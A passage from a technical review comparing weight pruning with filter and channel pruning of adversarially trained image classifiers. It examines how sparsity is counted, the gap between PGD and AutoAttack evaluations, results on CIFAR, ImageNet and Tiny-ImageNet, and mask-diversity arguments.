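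### TwinRep's reversal

On CIFAR, TwinRep is the only one of the four methods whose filter-pruned networks are more robust than its weight-pruned ones. Its margins, 1.37 and 0.30 points, are no larger than the variation between HYDRA's runs, and nobody has published the variation for TwinRep. On SVHN, TwinRep follows the usual order, with weight pruning ahead of filter pruning by 46.72 to 45.10 percent on ResNet18 and by 45.54 to 44.83 percent on VGG16. But single results on SVHN are noisy. TwinRep's filter-pruned ResNet18 scored 37.33 percent at 50 percent sparsity and 45.28 percent at 75 percent, and removing more filters is unlikely to have caused that eight-point improvement.

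TwinRep's weight pruning is also unremarkable. At 90 percent sparsity, its ResNet18 is 3.6 points less robust than FlyingBird's, which accounts for part of the reversal. But this doesn't explain why its filter-pruned ResNet18 loses so little accuracy as sparsity rises from 50 to 90 percent. Robust accuracy falls only from 45.58 to 44.30 percent, and clean accuracy from 79.90 to 78.41 percent. HARP's filter-pruned networks have a robust accuracy of 42.73 percent at 50 percent sparsity, lower than TwinRep's at 90 percent. Either TwinRep finds much better filters to remove, or its 90 percent sparsity leaves a larger network than 90 percent does in other methods.

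### What 90 percent counts

Piras and colleagues define sparsity as the share of parameters removed, where a "parameter" can be a single weight, a kernel, a channel or a filter. Taken literally, this means a network at 90 percent filter sparsity has lost 90 percent of its filters. The benchmark doesn't list remaining weights or FLOPs separately, and each method's code may apply the sparsity target differently.

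Such a count can overstate how many weights remain in use, because each layer also loses the input channels that the previous layer no longer produces. Suppose pruning keeps 26 of the 256 filters in both the earlier example layer and the layer before it. The example layer's mask still has 59,904 ones, or 10.2 percent of the original weights, but only 26 × 26 × 3 × 3 = 6,084 weights, or 1.0 percent, still receive any information about the image. A plain network such as VGG16, pruned this way in every layer, would actually be about 99 percent sparse.

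Shortcuts make the difference smaller in ResNet18 because they keep many feature maps in use after pruning removes the filters that add to them. In a block of two equal layers, the first would keep about 10 percent of its weights and the second about 1 percent, so the block would be roughly 94.5 percent sparse.

For Robust-ADMM, *Adversarial Robustness vs Model Compression, or Both?* (Ye et al., 2019) sets a separate limit for each layer, on the number of nonzero weights in weight pruning and on the number of nonzero columns in column pruning. A column is one kernel position across all the layer's filters. If filter pruning follows the same scheme, weights that lose their input because of pruning in the previous layer don't count towards the target.

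A method could instead count the weights left after removing both the filters and their matching input channels. Under a uniform budget, 90 percent sparsity would then mean removing about 68 percent of the filters, and the original comparison would be fair. With that budget, a FLOPs target would remove nearly the same share of filters. It would require removing more weights if pruning fell mostly on late layers, where each weight is used in fewer operations.

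The benchmark's results show how much this could matter. The table compares each filter-pruned network's robust accuracy with that of weight-pruned networks at all three sparsity levels.

| Network | Method | Filters, 90% | Weights, 90% | Weights, 95% | Weights, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Robust-ADMM | 37.30 | 43.68 | 42.56 | 37.21 |
| ResNet18 | HARP | 41.59 | 45.40 | 45.69 | 45.50 |
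| ResNet18 | PwoA | 28.56 | 45.35 | 41.25 | 28.95 |
| ResNet18 | TwinRep | 44.30 | 42.93 | 41.47 | 36.10 |
| VGG16 | Robust-ADMM | 31.79 | 39.92 | 38.44 | 31.30 |
| VGG16 | HARP | 35.62 | 42.83 | 41.21 | 42.02 |
| VGG16 | PwoA | 18.39 | 30.49 | 26.39 | 15.43 |
| VGG16 | TwinRep | 42.14 | 41.84 | 40.81 | 38.49 |

If 90 percent counts filters, the fair comparison for a filter-pruned VGG16 is the weight-pruned network at 99 percent. The gap in robust accuracy then nearly disappears for Robust-ADMM (31.79 against 31.30 percent) and reverses for PwoA (18.39 against 15.43 percent). Their clean accuracies are also close, at 58.58 and 57.69 percent for Robust-ADMM and 57.71 and 58.36 percent for PwoA. This would be expected if the networks were equally small, although it could be a coincidence.

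On ResNet18, where the fair partner would be close to 95 percent, filter pruning still costs Robust-ADMM 5.3 points, HARP 4.1 and PwoA 12.7.

HARP's result holds however sparsity is counted. Its weight-pruned networks at 99 percent sparsity have higher robust accuracy than its filter-pruned networks at only 50 percent, with 45.50 versus 42.73 percent on ResNet18 and 42.02 versus 40.01 percent on VGG16. Even if keeping half the filters keeps only a quarter of the weights, the filter-pruned network has about 25 times as many weights as the weight-pruned one. This is the clearest evidence in the benchmark that removing filters lowers robust accuracy by more than the number of weights removed can explain, at least with HARP's way of choosing and training them.

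If TwinRep's 90 percent refers to filters, its advantage grows to 3.7 points on VGG16 and about 2.8 points on ResNet18. Resolving this would require listing the nonzero weights in each network after removing everything that no longer affects the output.

### How much PGD overstated robustness

Many of the original papers relied on PGD attacks to measure robustness, and the benchmark gives an idea of how much that inflated their results. TwinRep's paper reported 49.30 percent robust accuracy for a ResNet18 with 90 percent of its weights removed. Piras and colleagues measured 42.93 percent under AutoAttack, 6.37 points lower. For Robust-ADMM, they compared published results at 93.75 percent sparsity with their own at 90 percent, which should have been easier for the network. Robust accuracy was still lower in their tests, at 43.68 percent instead of 47.00 for weight pruning and 37.30 percent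 instead of 39.00 for filter pruning.

The attack explains only part of the difference, because the benchmark uses newly trained networks. The difficulty of reproducing the published results for MAD and RST shows how large the effect of retraining can be. Isolating the attack's effect would require running PGD and AutoAttack on the same trained network.

In the cases that Piras and colleagues list, the published PGD accuracies exceed their AutoAttack accuracies by about 3 to 6 points for weight pruning and about 2 to 3 points for filter pruning. PGD may therefore overestimate the robustness of weight-pruned networks more, in which case comparisons that use only PGD would exaggerate the advantage of weight pruning. With Robust-ADMM on ResNet18, for example, weight pruning leads filter pruning by 8 points in the published PGD figures and by 6.4 points under AutoAttack. This is only a possibility,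 because the examples are few and two of the four weight-pruning methods listed have no filter-pruning entry.

A stronger attack could also change whether weight or filter pruning appears better. TwinRep's published robust accuracy under PGD was 49.30 percent with 90 percent of the weights removed and 48.60 percent with 50 percent of the filters removed. Under AutoAttack, the benchmark's figures for the same settings are 42.93 and 45.58 percent.

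AutoAttack at 8/255 still measures robustness at only one perturbation limit. Piras and colleagues plotted robustness over many limits for three weight-pruning methods and found that the ranking changed with the limit. HARP was the most robust against small perturbations, FlyingBird in a narrow range around 8/255, and HYDRA against larger ones. The difference between weight and filter pruning could also vary with the limit.

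### Dynamic Network Rewiring on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Kundu and colleagues compared channel pruning with unstructured sparsity in 2020 using DNR. Their test has one advantage over the benchmark, because the same training procedure produces both kinds of network and differs only in whether it removes individual weights or whole channels. They measured robustness with seven-step PGD at 8/255 and a step size of 0.01, so their absolute robust accuracy figures are probably too high.

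With weight pruning, DNR compressed VGG16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 by about 20 times with a negligible drop in clean or robust accuracy. Channel pruning compressed the models by only about two times before accuracy fell. As compression increased further, channel pruning lost both clean and robust accuracy faster than weight pruning.

In a separate test on CIFAR-10, Kundu and colleagues kept 5 percent of the weights in the weight-pruned networks and 50 percent in the channel-pruned ones. The weight-pruned VGG16 scored 43.21 percent under PGD, compared with 42.36 percent for the channel-pruned version. On ResNet18, the channel-pruned network did slightly better, with 48.33 percent against 47.35. The two methods' clean accuracies were within a percentage point of each other on both networks.

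The factor of ten may be too large. When DNR removes a layer's input channels, the filters that produced them remain in the previous layer, and Kundu and colleagues may have counted these useless filters as remaining weights. One of their channel-pruned networks kept 74 percent of its channels and, by their count, 69 percent of its weights. If every layer kept the same share of its channels, removing the matching filters too would leave about 55 percent of the weights, which suggests that the 69 percent includes those filters. With them removed, a VGG16 with half its channels could shrink to about a quarter of its weights, and weight pruning would compress the network about five times as much as channel pruning.

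The attack settings are a smaller concern for the comparison itself. When Kundu and colleagues raised the number of PGD steps and the perturbation limit, accuracy fell for both patterns, and by similar amounts as the limit grew. They took these trends as evidence that the networks did not merely appear robust because the attack lacked useful gradients. A gradient-free attack, such as the one in AutoAttack, would have checked this more directly. For each network, they reported the version with the highest clean test accuracy, which may not have been the most robust.

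### When filter pruning seemed to preserve robustness

Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2019) reached a different conclusion in an earlier study, *Towards Compact and Robust Deep Neural Networks*. They pruned adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 by magnitude, alternating small pruning steps with five passes of adversarial fine-tuning for up to 40 steps, and tested the results with ten-step PGD at 8/255. Wide-ResNet-28-5 is a residual network with 28 layers and five times the usual number of filters. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

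| Network | Removed | Weight pruning | Filter pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (dense: 81.6 / 43.3) | 50% | 80.9 / 41.4 | 80.5 / 45.3 |
| VGG16 | 75% | 80.2 / 40.8 | 78.5 / 47.6 |
| VGG16 | 90% | 78.4 / 39.8 | 69.0 / 41.6 |
| Wide-ResNet-28-5 (dense: 85.1 / 42.6) | 50% | 85.0 / 41.1 | 82.3 / 44.5 |
| Wide-ResNet-28-5 | 75% | 84.7 / 39.8 | 76.1 / 43.6 |
| Wide-ResNet-28-5 | 90% | 84.5 / 39.7 | 64.4 / 34.3 |

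Sehwag and colleagues concluded that filter pruning reduces clean accuracy more than weight pruning does, but robust accuracy comparatively less. Five of the six rows fit this conclusion. The exception is the Wide-ResNet at 90 percent, where filter pruning lost 5.4 points more robust accuracy and 20 points more clean accuracy than weight pruning. Their mask for structured pruning has one entry per filter, so 90 percent most likely refers to filters. The filter-pruned VGG16 may therefore have had only a tenth as many useful weights as the weight-pruned one, which would make the overall result more impressive.

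The dense baseline is the main reason for doubt. Removing three quarters of VGG16's filters appears to raise its robust accuracy from 43.3 to 47.6 percent, although robust training normally benefits from a larger network. Sehwag and colleagues also trained smaller versions of VGG16 from scratch, with randomly chosen filters left out. The version with half the filters scored 44.9 percent, also above the full network. Their dense model was therefore probably less robust than it could have been, and the pruned networks received up to 200 more passes of adversarial training. But a weak baseline affects both pruning patterns, so it can't explain why filter pruning outperformed weight pruning.

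Attack strength might explain this result, since ten-step PGD can miss adversarial examples and no one has run AutoAttack on these networks. Sehwag and colleagues avoided this problem in another test. They trained some networks so that a mathematical procedure could verify their predictions, then counted the images for which it proved that no perturbation within 2/255 would change a correct answer. This verified accuracy is a lower bound on true robustness, so a weak attack cannot inflate it.

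On a network called CIFAR-large, which started at 51.0 percent verified accuracy, weight pruning was better at every level:

- At 50 percent removed, 51.0 percent for weights and 47.5 for filters.
- At 75 percent, 48.6 and 44.5.
- At 90 percent, 45.5 and 35.5.

A second network had a robust accuracy of 42.3 percent before pruning. Filter pruning did slightly better than weight pruning at 50 percent removed (35.6 against 34.1 percent) and much worse at 75 percent removed (23.5 against 35.3 percent). At 90 percent, filter pruning deleted every filter in some layers, and Sehwag and colleagues reported no result.

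These verification figures use a smaller perturbation limit and different training, so they don't directly contradict the PGD table. They do suggest that the table's favourable result for filter pruning doesn't hold generally. It also remains uncertain whether the pruning ratios are comparable, because at 90 percent a filter-pruned network may be far smaller than a weight-pruned one.

Fine-tuning repairs much of the initial damage from pruning. Before fine-tuning, VGG16 had 40.0 percent robust accuracy with half its weights removed and 19.0 percent with half its filters removed. The Wide-ResNet had 33.4 and 10.0 percent, the latter no better than chance. Fine-tuning therefore has much more to repair after filter pruning, and it has to be adversarial. When Sehwag and colleagues fine-tuned on clean images instead, VGG16 with 90 percent of its filters removed recovered to 86.4 percent clean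 accuracy but had no robust accuracy. With 90 percent of its weights removed, it still had 22.9 percent robust accuracy.

More recent experiments contradict the idea that filter pruning mainly reduces clean accuracy. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports structured pruning of an adversarially trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, layer by layer, followed by fine-tuning until the network stopped improving. Robust accuracy fell much faster than clean accuracy, even when the fine-tuning was adversarial, so training on clean images can't be the only cause. The experiment has no matching weight-pruned network, so it can't show how much of the loss comes from removing whole structures.

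Dangarikar and Merkel (2026), in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, removed only individual weights, so they don't compare the patterns either. They used a three-layer network that classifies handwritten digits. Under 40-step PGD, the dense model had 91.2 percent accuracy and the version with 80 percent of its weights removed had 89.6 percent, with standard deviations of about one point. Digits are much easier to classify than CIFAR images, and we can probably infer little about filter pruning at high compression from a network with that much spare capacity.

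### Networks without adversarial training

Structured pruning has looked most beneficial in networks not trained on adversarial examples. In *On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness*, Jordao and Pedrini (2021) removed filters or layers from ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, fine-tuned them on clean images, and measured their accuracy under a single-step gradient attack at 8/255. Removing filters from ResNet56 raised this accuracy by 3.68 points, and removing layers raised it by 3.20. Filter pruning raised it by 0.64 points on MobileNetV2 but lowered it by 2.21 points on VGG16.

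A single-step attack is a poor test of a network with no adversarial training. If pruning changes the loss surface so that the first gradient points in a less useful direction, the attack fails more often even though a harmful perturbation is still nearby. Jordao and Pedrini also tested blurring, contrast changes and blocked-out patches, where pruning often helped. Resistance to those changes is useful, but it differs from robustness to a worst-case perturbation. They didn't include weight pruning, so we can't tell from their gains which pruning pattern is better.

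Vora, Patwari and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models*, found that pruning up to half the filters barely changed adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10. Their attacker creates adversarial examples against the unpruned model and uses them on the pruned one. This setup is realistic when the original model is public and the pruned version is not, but it doesn't test attacks by someone with direct access to the pruned network.

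Their baseline also had too little accuracy under attack for pruning to reduce it much. The unpruned ResNet50 had 7.8 percent accuracy under PGD, below the 10 percent expected from guessing among ten classes, and versions pruned by one common criterion had 7.1 to 8.3 percent. The PGD perturbation limit was 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost ten times the usual 8/255.

*Pruning in the Face of Adversaries* (Merkle, Samsinger and Schöttle, 2021) provides the most useful evidence in this group because it compares weight, kernel and filter pruning under the same procedure. It tests four networks at compression ratios up to 64, using attacks that craft each perturbation against the pruned network itself. Under PGD, moderate pruning left robust accuracy roughly unchanged, while heavy pruning reduced it considerably. Filter pruning had no special advantage over weight or kernel pruning.

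Merkle and colleagues found that filter-pruned networks were consistently more robust than weight-pruned ones to the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation by Euclidean distance instead of limiting the change to each colour value. At high compression, some were also more robust than the dense model. Removing filters by magnitude worked better at moderate compression, and removing them at random worked better at higher compression.

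Merkle and colleagues give detailed results for a ResNet18 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and report the same pattern for two smaller networks on CIFAR-10. They averaged five training runs, but for ResNet18 they attacked only 256 test images, so sampling error alone could account for differences of a few points. They assumed that pruning does not disrupt the gradients an attack relies on, and did not check this with a gradient-free attack. If filter pruning made the Carlini–Wagner search less effective, the networks would look more robust than they were. The advantage could also be real but specific to Euclidean distance, which would make it a poor guide to results under the usual limit on each colour value.

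Filter pruning also greatly reduced these networks' clean accuracy. At a compression ratio of 16, the ResNet18's accuracy was 86.0 percent after weight pruning across the whole network and 66.6 percent after filter pruning by the same magnitude rule. Even before pruning, the networks had little robustness to PGD. A perturbation of 1/255, an eighth of the standard limit on CIFAR-10, reduced the dense model's accuracy from about 86 to 35 percent.

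## Robust accuracy after pruning on ImageNet and Tiny-ImageNet

On CIFAR-10, the best methods can remove 90 percent, and sometimes 99 percent, of a network's weights with little loss of robust accuracy. Pruning ImageNet networks this heavily reduces robust accuracy much more. Zhao and Wressnegger pruned individual weights from an adversarially trained ResNet50 with HARP, HYDRA and Robust-ADMM. At 90 percent sparsity, the network lost more than a fifth of its robust accuracy even with the best of the three methods.

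### Weight pruning on ImageNet

The dense ResNet50 was trained with Free adversarial training, which saves time by using each gradient calculation to update both the weights and the perturbation. Zhao and Wressnegger tested every network with AutoAttack at 4/255. The last two columns of the table give robust accuracy after pruning as a share of the dense model's, first for this ResNet50 and then for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10.

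| Method | Sparsity | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Share kept, ImageNet | Share kept, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0% | 60.25 | 28.79 | 100% | 100% |
| HARP | 90% | 55.21 | 22.57 | 78% | 92–100% |
| HYDRA | 90% | 49.44 | 19.88 | 69% | 95% |
| Robust-ADMM | 90% | 35.26 | 11.01 | 38% | 98% |
| HARP | 99% | 34.62 | 11.24 | 39% | 101% |
| HYDRA | 99% | 27.00 | 10.09 | 35% | 90% |
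| Robust-ADMM | 99% | 11.41 | 3.69 | 13% | 83% |

The CIFAR-10 shares at 99 percent sparsity come from Zhao and Wressnegger's own tests. Those at 90 percent come from Piras and colleagues' 2024 benchmark and 2025 S2AP tests, which disagree somewhat about HARP.

On ImageNet, pruning reduces robust accuracy by a larger proportion than clean accuracy. At 90 percent sparsity, HARP loses 8 percent of its clean accuracy and 22 percent of its robust accuracy. The other two methods also lose a larger proportion of their robust accuracy at both sparsity levels, so measuring only clean accuracy would underestimate the damage.

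The choice of method also matters more than it did on CIFAR-10. HARP at 99 percent sparsity has about the same clean and robust accuracy as Robust-ADMM at 90 percent, with a tenth as many weights. Part of this gap may come from the shortened ImageNet schedule, since Robust-ADMM normally uses 100 epochs for pruning alone.

The contrast with CIFAR-10 has several possible causes besides the dataset. The ImageNet network is deeper, its fine-tuning was shorter, and the perturbation limit was half as large. Spare capacity is probably an important factor, since a network that must separate 1,000 classes under attack has fewer weights to spare than one that separates ten. In *HYDRA*, Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020) found a similar effect of network width on CIFAR-10. Removing 90 percent of the weights lowered robust accuracy by only 0.3 points in a very wide residual network, but by more than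 a point in a narrower version.

Sehwag and colleagues pruned a ResNet50 on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 4/255 and tested it with a PGD attack of 50 steps and ten restarts. The dense model's robust accuracy was 32.0 percent. Their pruning method, HYDRA, reached 21.4 percent at 95 percent sparsity and 13.0 percent at 99 percent, compared with 19.6 and 9.8 percent for magnitude pruning. At 99 percent sparsity, HYDRA's top-five robust accuracy was 31.2 percent, about half of the dense model's 61.1 percent, while its top-one robust accuracy was only 41 percent of the dense model's.

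Zhao and Wressnegger ran both PGD and AutoAttack on the same trained networks, which separates the effect of the attack from that of retraining. The dense ResNet50 scored 32.82 percent under ten-step PGD, four points more than under AutoAttack. For HARP, the difference was 4.5 points at 90 percent sparsity and 3.4 points at 99 percent. PGD alone would make pruning look somewhat less harmful than it is, since HARP at 99 percent sparsity appears to keep 45 percent of the dense model's robust accuracy under PGD but 39 percent under AutoAttack.

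The S2AP tests show where the loss begins. In 2025, Piras and colleagues pruned the same dense ResNet50 to four sparsity levels. Unmodified HARP had the following robust accuracy:

- 33.01 percent at 80 percent sparsity, or 90 percent of the dense figure.
- 24.05 percent at 90 percent sparsity, or 65 percent of it.
- 21.12 percent at 95 percent sparsity, or 57 percent of it.
- 12.92 percent at 99 percent sparsity, or 35 percent of it.

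S2AP, which makes the mask less sensitive to small changes in the importance scores, added about one to three points of robust accuracy at each sparsity level. Robust accuracy fell substantially from 80 to 90 percent sparsity with or without S2AP.

These figures can safely be compared with each other, but not with those in the table. Piras and colleagues report a robust accuracy of 36.82 percent for the dense network, eight points above Zhao and Wressnegger's AutoAttack result for the same model and also above their PGD result. Piras and colleagues describe their attack as AutoAttack at 8/255, which should have produced a lower number than a test at 4/255. Their ImageNet evaluation must have differed in some way that they don't explain.

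### Why ERK and LAMP budgets fail on ImageNet

HYDRA normally removes the same share of weights from every layer. Zhao and Wressnegger tested it with ERK and LAMP, two methods from ordinary pruning that remove different shares from different layers. ERK keeps a number of weights in each layer proportional to the sum of the layer's dimensions. LAMP ranks weights across the whole network after adjusting for the magnitude of the other weights in their layer. On CIFAR-10 at 99 percent sparsity, ERK raised the PGD accuracy of HYDRA's ResNet18 from 45.84 to 49.17 percent, and LAMP raised it to 50.07 percent.

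On ImageNet, both made HYDRA worse. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Method and budget | 90% sparsity | 99% sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| HYDRA, uniform | 49.08 / 19.76 | 27.88 / 10.01 |
| HYDRA, ERK | 44.69 / 17.42 | 24.38 / 8.64 |
| HYDRA, LAMP | 44.43 / 16.95 | 22.57 / 7.78 |
| HARP, learned budget | 55.21 / 22.57 | 34.62 / 11.24 |

The losses of 1.4 to 2.8 points in robust accuracy are several times the variation of about 0.3 to 0.4 points that Zhao and Wressnegger report for uniform HYDRA. They come from the particular way ERK and LAMP distribute the weights, not from unevenness itself, since HARP's learned budget is also uneven and gives the best results in the table.

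Zhao and Wressnegger plotted the layer budgets at 99 percent sparsity and found that ERK and LAMP spread the remaining weights fairly evenly across the layers. HARP kept more in the early layers and in the final linear layer, which turns the network's features into class scores. They suggest that HARP therefore preserves more information about the input and output. They based this on the plots and did not test it by changing the budget of those layers alone.

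We can check part of the explanation using ERK's formula. At 99 percent sparsity, ERK would keep the whole final layer of a CIFAR-10 ResNet18 but prune the final layer of an ImageNet ResNet50 more than a uniform budget would. The CIFAR-10 layer connects 512 features to ten classes, so it has only 5,120 weights, of which a uniform budget keeps 51. The ImageNet layer connects 2,048 features to 1,000 classes and has about two million weights. A uniform budget keeps 20,480 of them, or about 20 per class, while ERK would keep roughly 15,000.

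Lost input information may help explain why ERK does worse than HARP. It can't explain why ERK does worse than uniform pruning, because ERK would keep more weights in ResNet50's first layer (about 395, compared with 94 under a uniform budget).

The large 3 by 3 convolutions near the end of the network are another possible cause. Each has 2.36 million weights in both ResNet18 and ResNet50, and a uniform budget at 99 percent sparsity keeps about 23,600 of them. ERK would keep around 12,500 in ResNet18 but only around 5,000 in ResNet50, because the deeper network has many more layers sharing its budget. These late convolutions produce features that distinguish classes, and a network with ten classes can probably lose more of those features than a network with 1,000.

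That account is inferred from layer sizes, and it applies more directly to ERK than to LAMP, whose budget depends on the trained weights. It is also unclear how much of the failure comes from ImageNet itself, because Zhao and Wressnegger changed the dataset and the architecture together. Running HYDRA with ERK on a CIFAR-10 ResNet50 would help separate the two effects. A layer-wise rule that works on CIFAR-10 still needs to be tested on ImageNet before anyone relies on it there.

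### Channel pruning on Tiny-ImageNet

Tiny-ImageNet, with 200 classes, lies between the two datasets in difficulty and is the largest with published results for both pruning patterns under the same robust training method. Kundu and colleagues used DNR to prune an adversarially trained VGG16, then attacked it with seven-step PGD at 8/255.

| Version | Compression ratio | Channels left | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy |
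|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1× | 100% | 50.91 | 13.87 |
| Weight pruning | 20.63× | 98.52% | 51.71 | 14.46 |
| Channel pruning | 1.45× | 74% | 51.09 | 13.54 |

Weight pruning appears to compress this network 14 times as much as channel pruning without reducing robustness. The table has no channel-pruned network beyond 1.45 times compression, though, so it doesn't show how quickly robustness would fall with further channel pruning. Kundu and colleagues' weight count may also include unused filters, and without them the ratio would be about 1.8.

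The differences in robust accuracy are also small. With 10,000 test images and accuracies near 14 percent, sampling error alone is about 0.35 points, as large as the gap between the dense and channel-pruned networks.

The low baseline makes damage from pruning even harder to detect. A dense model that fails on 86 percent of attacked images has little robustness to lose, and a seven-step attack probably overstates how much it has. Better training could raise the baseline. Zhao and Wressnegger used HARP to prune the weights of a VGG16 at the same 20.63 times compression, following Kundu and colleagues' training settings and evaluation. The pruned network reached 15.84 percent accuracy under PGD, two points above the dense network in the table, and 50.35 percent clean accuracy, slightly below DNR's.

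Bai, Tabia and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Adaptive Pruning with Module Robustness Sensitivity*, pushed channel pruning much further on the same dataset. Their method, MRPF, measures how much the adversarial loss rises when each layer's weights change slightly, and removes fewer channels from the layers where it rises most. On Tiny-ImageNet, they fine-tuned a pruned ResNet50 on data that included a small share of adversarial examples, and attacked it with PGD at 8/255.

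With 73 percent of its FLOPs removed, the network had 59.63 percent clean accuracy and 25.26 percent PGD accuracy. With 89 percent removed, it had 55.96 percent clean accuracy and 20.82 percent PGD accuracy. The second network uses about 40 percent as many FLOPs as the first, and in relative terms its robust accuracy is 18 percent lower and its clean accuracy 6 percent lower. Channel pruning at this scale therefore reduces robustness faster than clean accuracy, as weight pruning does on ImageNet.

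How much robust accuracy is lost to pruning in total remains unknown because the dense network is not a suitable baseline. It scored only 9.28 percent under PGD with 62.40 percent clean accuracy, which suggests that it had no adversarial training. With 75 percent of FLOPs removed, a network fine-tuned with adversarial examples scored 21.30 percent under PGD, more than double the dense network's score. The fine-tuning is responsible for this gain, since a network pruned in the same way but fine-tuned without adversarial examples scored 7.46 percent.

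Bai and colleagues did not test a weight-pruned network on Tiny-ImageNet, and their absolute accuracy figures need independent confirmation. On CIFAR-10, they report 55.39 percent under AutoAttack for a channel-pruned VGG16. That is ten points more than Zhao and Wressnegger's dense VGG16 achieved after training with the same TRADES loss, a surprisingly large advantage for a smaller network.

### What CIFAR can predict for ImageNet

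There is no known test of filter or channel pruning on an adversarially trained ImageNet network, whether convolutional or vision transformer, though one may exist. There is therefore no known comparison with weight pruning at matched compression. S2AP (Piras and colleagues) covers both ImageNet and channel pruning, but it prunes channels only on CIFAR-10. HARP's channel-pruning results are also for CIFAR-10.

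Jordao and Pedrini removed whole structures from ImageNet networks and reported gains in robustness. However, as in their CIFAR-10 experiments, they used weak attacks on networks that had not been adversarially trained.

Vision transformers have had even less attention. These networks split an image into patches and use mostly linear layers instead of convolutions. Piras and colleagues describe their CIFAR-10 experiment as the first adversarial pruning of a transformer. With HYDRA, robust accuracy fell from 26.45 percent at 20 percent weight sparsity to 24.71 percent at 50 percent, but they did not test structured pruning. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* started with transformers trained on ImageNet and encouraged whole neurons to become zero. It measured robustness on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, so it has no ImageNet robustness figures either.

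CIFAR results are a reasonable guide to which kind of pruning lowers robust accuracy more on ImageNet. Sehwag and colleagues found that a dense VGG16 had 51.9 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. After pruning with HYDRA, it had 49.5 percent with 90 percent of its weights removed, but only 38.0 percent with half its filters removed. On ImageNet, removing 90 percent of the weights with HYDRA already lowers robust accuracy by almost a third. The network has less spare capacity there, so removing filters would probably lower robust accuracy at least as much as removing the same number of weights individually.

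The size of the gap on ImageNet is much harder to predict. On CIFAR-10, it ranged from almost nothing to more than 16 points depending on the method, and dense networks have lower robust accuracy on ImageNet. The failure of ERK and LAMP suggests that the best method may also change. It is also unclear from the CIFAR results how many filters an ImageNet network could lose before its robustness starts to fall.

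A direct test looks feasible. The dense ResNet50 already exists, and HARP can prune channels to a chosen FLOPs target. Piras and colleagues timed five passes of HARP's mask search on ImageNet at about 15 hours on one GPU, and 25 passes of fine-tuning would probably take a few days. After counting each finished network's nonzero weights and FLOPs, one could compare it with the weight-pruned versions under AutoAttack.

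## Mask freedom and network width as an explanation

Filter pruning has far fewer masks to choose from than weight pruning, and it leaves a narrower network, with fewer feature maps in each layer. Both differences follow from the definitions of the two methods and could explain filter pruning's lower accuracy, but it is harder to say how much of the measured loss they account for.

### Every filter mask is also a weight mask

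A filter mask is a weight mask whose entries are the same throughout each filter. Removing the matching input channels from the next layer sets more entries to zero, but the result is still a weight mask. Let $U_k$ be the set of all weight masks with at most $k$ ones, and $F_k$ the set of filter masks with at most $k$ ones, so that $F_k$ is a subset of $U_k$. For any mask $m$, let $R(m)$ be the lowest adversarial training loss that the surviving weights can reach:

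$$R(m)=\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta\odot m,\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i)$$

Then

$$\min_{m\in U_k} R(m)\ \le\ \min_{m\in F_k} R(m)$$

The best filter mask belongs to $U_k$, so the lowest loss in $U_k$ can't be higher than that mask's loss. This holds for any network, dataset or loss, even if the weights stay frozen during the mask search.

By the same reasoning, the best weight mask does at least as well as the best 2:4 mask. This reasoning can't be used to compare 2:4 masks with filter masks at equal weight counts, because neither set contains the other. A filter that survives whole keeps four weights in every group of four, but 2:4 allows only two. If half the filters are removed from every layer, however, each surviving filter uses only half its input channels, and the channels can be reordered so that every group of four contains two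 that are still in use. The half-width network therefore satisfies the 2:4 rule in the layers that 2:4 pruning covers, but it has only about half as many weights as the rule allows.

The inequality applies to the best possible mask, the true worst-case loss and the training images, and real experiments depart from all three. An algorithm may find a nearly optimal filter mask but a far from optimal weight mask, because there are many more weight masks to search. PGD only approximates the worst-case loss. A lower training loss may not lead to higher robust accuracy on test images, especially since adversarial training overfits more than ordinary training.

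Every pruned network is a special case of the dense one, so by the same argument the dense network has the lowest training loss of all. Yet Sehwag and colleagues found that removing 90 percent of the weights from a Wide-ResNet-28-4 raised its robust accuracy on SVHN from 60.1 to 62.8 percent under PGD. Pruning also raised a smaller network's verified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 47.7 to 49.6 percent. The extra training during pruning may have helped, but these results show that a more robust network can come from a smaller set of possible networks. Exceptions such as TwinRep's reversal on CIFAR-10 are therefore compatible with the inequality.

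### Counting the masks

In an example layer, 64 filters have 576 weights each (64 input channels and a 3 by 3 window), and pruning removes half of the 36,864 total. The number of bits needed to specify one mask is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible masks.

| Pattern | Number of masks | Bits to specify one mask |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | $\binom{36864}{18432}$ | about 36,856 |
| 2:4 | $6^{9216}$ | about 23,823 |
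| Filter | $\binom{64}{32}$ | about 61 |

Weight pruning has almost one bit of choice per weight. Under 2:4 sparsity, there are six ways to keep two weights out of four, so each of the 9,216 groups contributes $\log_2 6 \approx 2.585$ bits. Filter pruning has only about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ possible masks, or 61 bits, which is the number of ways to pick half the weights of an 8 by 8 matrix. Choosing the layer's input channels as well would add at most another 61 bits.

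In *Accelerated Sparse Neural Training*, Hubara, Chmiel and colleagues (2021) propose ranking sparsity patterns by "mask diversity", the number of masks a pattern allows. They trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 at 50 percent sparsity under several patterns, and accuracy rose with mask diversity. They attribute this to restrictive patterns forcing pruning to remove some large weights. When they applied the patterns to the last layer of a trained ResNet50, those with higher mask diversity preserved more of the layer's total weight magnitude.

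The ranking is useful, but these experiments used ordinary training and did not include filter masks. The number of bits is also a poor guide to the size of an accuracy gap. Many weight masks are near-duplicates that differ only in which of two tiny weights they keep, so 600 times as many bits does not mean 600 times as much useful choice.

### When more choice helps

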